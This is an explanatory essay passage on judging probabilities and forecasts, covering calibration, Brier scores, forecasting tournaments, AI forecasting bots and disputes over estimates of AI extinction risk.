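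Resilience also affects what they should do. Suppose the brother can make a bet that gains him $15 if Adams wins and loses him $10 if Adams doesn't, and he thinks the call is equally likely to raise his probability to 90% or lower it to 10%. Without the call, he expects to gain $2.50 from betting. With it, he would bet at 90%, expecting to gain $12.50, and decline at 10%, so his average expected gain is $6.25. The call is therefore worth up to $3.75 to him. If his sister had the same bet on heads, ten more tosses of the coin would be worth nothing to her, because no result could make her refuse the bet.

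But if he has to bet now or never, the fragility of his 50% makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resilience therefore can't justify the Ellsberg choices. This failure is a fault only if those choices are rational. Ranges also need exact numbers for their limits, and someone who can't defend 45% for the toothpaste may find it just as hard to defend limits of 10% and 80%.

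### Reporting the knowledge behind the number

Several organisations give a probability along with a separate grade for the evidence. In 2010 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave its authors guidance with two scales. The likelihood scale defines "likely" as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. The confidence scale has five levels, based on the quality and amount of evidence and on how far experts agree.

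US intelligence analysts follow a 2015 directive that defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily misunderstand "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely". Broad bands can also reduce accuracy, as there is evidence that rounding good forecasters' exact percentages makes their forecasts less accurate.

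Terje Aven, a risk researcher, argues that a risk assessment should describe the background knowledge K as well as the probability. In a scheme he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is weak if the assumptions greatly simplify the problem, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or nobody understands the processes well. An analyst might give a 10% probability both to Neutron failing on its first flight and to a catastrophe from some future technology, but would grade the knowledge behind the second probability as much weaker.

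There is no agreed rule for acting on a probability together with a rating of the knowledge behind it. A launch director who receives "10%, weak knowledge" can order more tests or clear a larger area around the pad. But if her only response to the weak knowledge is to treat the 10% as 20%, the analyst might as well have reported 20%.

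## How can anyone tell whether such probabilities are any good?

Suppose an analyst gives Neutron's first flight a 10% probability of failure, and the rocket fails. This doesn't show that the analyst was wrong. As with Reichenbach's die, a single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 1.

One outcome provides a little evidence. A failure is twice as likely if its true probability is 20% rather than 10%, so it slightly favours an analyst who said 20% over one who said 10%. A forecaster's whole record is much more informative, even if every event in it was a one-off. Her forecasts may cover an election, a ceasefire, a court ruling and a rocket launch, which have little in common, but we can still count how many of the events she called 10% likely happened.

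### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives to a set of events match the proportion that occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, and a forecaster can have either without the other.

In an invented example, three people forecast 100 launches, of which 10 fail. Twenty of the rockets have new engines, and six of these fail. Four of the other 80 fail. The last column gives each person's average Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier, for which lower is better:

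| Forecaster | Probability of failure, new engine | Probability of failure, other rockets | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Leo | 30% | 5% | 0.080 |
| Nina | 50% | 1% | 0.089 |

Priya is perfectly calibrated, but an insurer couldn't use her forecasts to decide which launches to charge more for. Leo is also calibrated, and he picks out the risky rockets. Nina picks out the same rockets but exaggerates the difference in risk, which removes nearly all of her advantage over Priya.

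We can split the Brier score into parts that show this:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the overall failure rate, so the last term is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, for everybody. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a forecast and the failure rate among the flights that received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those failure rates and *b*. Leo and Nina both have a resolution of 0.010, but Nina's miscalibration is 0.009 and Leo's is 0.

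### Why calibration is useful

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns those into a number. A weather service, for example, feeds measurements of temperature and air pressure into a computer model. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on the rate among women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she could rightly call this her own risk, as long as we remember that another method might have given her a different one.

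By his definition, forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The probabilities can differ, so forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60% are calibrated if exactly one of the three events happens.

He uses the example of an umbrella to explain why this is useful. Suppose carrying one on a dry day costs you 1, and getting caught in the rain without one costs you 3. You should then carry it whenever the probability of rain is above 25%. On 100 days with a forecast of 20%, you would leave it at home and expect a total cost of 60, compared with 80 for carrying it every day. If the forecasts are calibrated, those will be the actual costs. But if it rains on 40 of the 100 days, leaving the umbrella at home costs 120, and carrying it would have cost 60.

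The forecasts must be calibrated on events that matter equally to the person using them. Suppose a company gives each of 100 possible faults a probability of 10%. Ninety of the faults would cost $1 million each and the other ten would cost $100 million each, so the company expects nine small faults and one large one, a loss of $109 million. If five small faults and five large ones occur, the forecasts are calibrated overall, since ten of the 100 faults occurred, but the company loses $505 million.

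Höltgen's account explains how probabilities can guide action without assuming that events have true probabilities or that the numbers represent anyone's beliefs. It is less helpful for someone facing one grave decision. Höltgen accepts that if we make only a few high-stakes decisions, such as which breast cancer treatment to choose, it is too much to assume that the forecasts will be calibrated over so few cases, so he suggests more caution than in everyday decisions.

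A good record is still some reason to trust the next forecast. Suppose a method's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average across a large population of events. Höltgen shows that at most about 10% of random samples of 200 events would show an average error below five points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. This is reassuring if the next event is like a random draw from the same population, but we don't know whether an event of a new kind is like that.

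### Forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock began collecting and scoring forecasts, and over about two decades 284 experts made tens of thousands of them about politics and economics. On average the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

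In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services started a four-year forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned volunteers to get training in probability or none, and to work alone or in groups. Both training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, describes the project's research as the strongest trial evidence that teams outperform individuals.

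The project called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. About 70% of them were still in the top group a year later. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have stayed there, so some people are better than others at forecasting events of this type.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 of the project's forecasts to test whether exact percentages contain useful information. They rounded the forecasts to coarser scales, including one that matches the seven verbal categories US intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. If the difference between 60% and 70% had been arbitrary, as critics of such numbers often suspect, rounding should not have reduced accuracy.

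Rounding a calibrated forecast from *p* to *q* worsens the average Brier score by (*p* − *q*)². Rounding 62% to 60% worsens the score by only 0.0004, but rounding it to 50% worsens it by 0.0144. Changing 1% to 5% worsens it by 0.0016, which seems trivial even though the stated risk becomes five times as large.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a more recent and much larger analysis, covering about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, although the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can therefore be well calibrated across a million questions but poorly calibrated on the ones people care about most, which is Höltgen's reason for asking which set matters.

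### People and AI systems

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary tournament questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these average leads for the professionals, in points per question:

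| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result has a *p*-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would occur in about 94% of such contests. This doesn't prove the teams are equal. The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

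Choosing forecasters by their record made a large difference. Adding the weaker bots made the team much worse, and the full team of 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment objects that the comparison used a frozen set of human forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions with each other and update their answers. This is a reasonable complaint about who is ahead, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. But we can score a bot's forecasts in exactly the same way as a person's, whether or not the bot has any beliefs, and this matters more to the question of what makes a probability good.

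### Rare events

Scoring works much less well for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 different disasters a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, and none of them happens. If the disasters are independent, the probability of this record depends on the true rate:

| True rate | Probability of no disasters in 300 | Probability of no disasters in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | practically 0 |
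| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |

The 300 forecasts are fairly good evidence that the true rate isn't as high as 1 in 100. But they hardly help us decide between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the forecaster could be overstating every risk tenfold without anybody noticing. We would need about 3,000 forecasts to separate those two rates equally well, and about 3 million to separate 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million.

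The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to argue that overestimates of small risks are undetectable in practice. One forecaster always gives an event's true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a probability of one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster gets the better score, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which is based on the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

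These numbers are so large mainly because the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on those with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough with either score. About 1,000 of those questions would be about such low-probability events. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of these events to happen, but only about five would.

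A large platform could collect that many questions, though one person couldn't. Even then, the result would show only a general habit of overstating small risks, not whether a particular forecast of 1% should have been one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They conclude that a forecaster whose estimates span a wide range should report a number near the top of that range.

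A Bayesian can reply that this isn't necessarily a distortion. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an event's chance is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 1 in 100. Averaging these, as in the earlier example of unknown rocket failure rates, gives her a credence of about 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the higher chance but a thousand times the lower one, and forecasting it gives her the best expected result on both scores.

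### Does skill carry over to new kinds of event?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting one kind of question needn't extend to another. In their example, few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Forecasting accuracy can differ even between kinds of question that look quite similar. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

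The institute is now using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study such questions. Researchers can load a saved game and play it forward many times, so a war that happens once in one game has a frequency across the replays. They can also change one thing in the saved game and measure its effect. Nobody can do this with real history, but skill at predicting the game might not carry over to predicting the world.

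Forecasts of AI progress test whether forecasting skill carries over. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months on questions about catastrophes (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023). Most of the long-range questions can't be scored for decades, but the institute was able to score some of the near-term ones in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

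The two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought a long-run catastrophe was. The early results therefore couldn't show which side to trust in the longer-range dispute.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it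 had reached 94% by September.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Alexander, even in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one that September.

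Other forecasts of AI did well. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

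The misses are also not independent. Someone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time, so ten such misses may be closer to one mistake than to ten. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general lack of skill. But a forecaster also can't rely on the errors cancelling out, because averaging forecasts about a technology won't correct a mistaken assumption they all share, whether they come from one person or many.

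### The dispute over extinction from AI

Some people use forecasts to argue that governments should treat extinction from AI as a major risk. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of that risk by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimates of an expert at the upper quartile of their group and a superforecaster at the lower quartile of theirs differ by a factor of at least 100. The experts and superforecasters had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

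Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all of them fail here:

- **Past cases.** There is no close reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different from the loss of control over a superintelligent machine.
- **A model.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.
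- **A track record.** No forecaster has a record on similar events, and small risks are especially hard to score.

They object only to using these estimates in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's opinion doesn't count as one. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on those.

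Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find reference classes anyway. He estimated the chance that AI with superhuman general abilities will cause human extinction by 2070, using classes such as these:

| Reference class | Weighted average risk of extinction | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Other suggested causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
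| Species facing a newly arrived, far more intelligent species | 6.7% | 67% |

His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The difficulty seems to be having too many loosely relevant classes, more than having none.

The figures for inventions also depend heavily on the prior, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. With the Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff used, the risk is about 6% after seven harmless cases and 0.6% after eighty. These figures are close to the top and bottom of his range for this class. The answer can therefore change tenfold depending on whether we count broad categories of invention or individual inventions.

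Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and recommends adjusting the results for other evidence. He thinks it is still useful because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low probability. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, for example, is probably giving heavy weight to what humans did to other species. An opponent can then argue about that comparison instead of the 10%.

Defenders of numerical forecasts also argue that verbal forecasts are worse. People who reject the numbers still make claims about the future, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. This is also a probability judgment about an unprecedented event, and it is harder to check because it has no number.

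Numbers don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that label for someone whose estimate is about a thousand times smaller. They think vague fears become precise-looking numbers and then turn back into vague fears when politicians read them.

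A better argument for numbers is that they make people accountable, because a view about extinction usually has consequences that we can check sooner. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first also gives a 1% chance that an AI system will shut down a national power grid within five years, and the second gives 50%. If a shutdown happens, the second person gave that outcome 50 times the probability that the first did. If none happens, the first person gave that outcome about twice the probability that the second did. Either result is some evidence about whose view of AI is more accurate.

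But a forecast tests only some of the forecaster's beliefs. A person could be right about power grids and wrong about whether humanity would recover from much worse attacks. The same limit applies to Todd's results. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if we trust any of the extinction estimates, we should trust those of the forecasting experts. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress since then weakens that advice. But it doesn't show that the AI experts' higher estimates are right, because faster progress on mathematics problems doesn't measure how likely people are to lose control of AI.

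The two sides also start from very different priors, and there is little evidence so far that could bring those priors together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. The tournament's organisers traced many disagreements about AI risk to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

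Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A defender of forecasts can accept the first part of this advice and use the estimates to apply it. Every estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 justifies a precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 1 in 100,000. But if a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 1 in 100, the decision depends on which of those estimates is used, and no forecaster yet has a record that could settle that.
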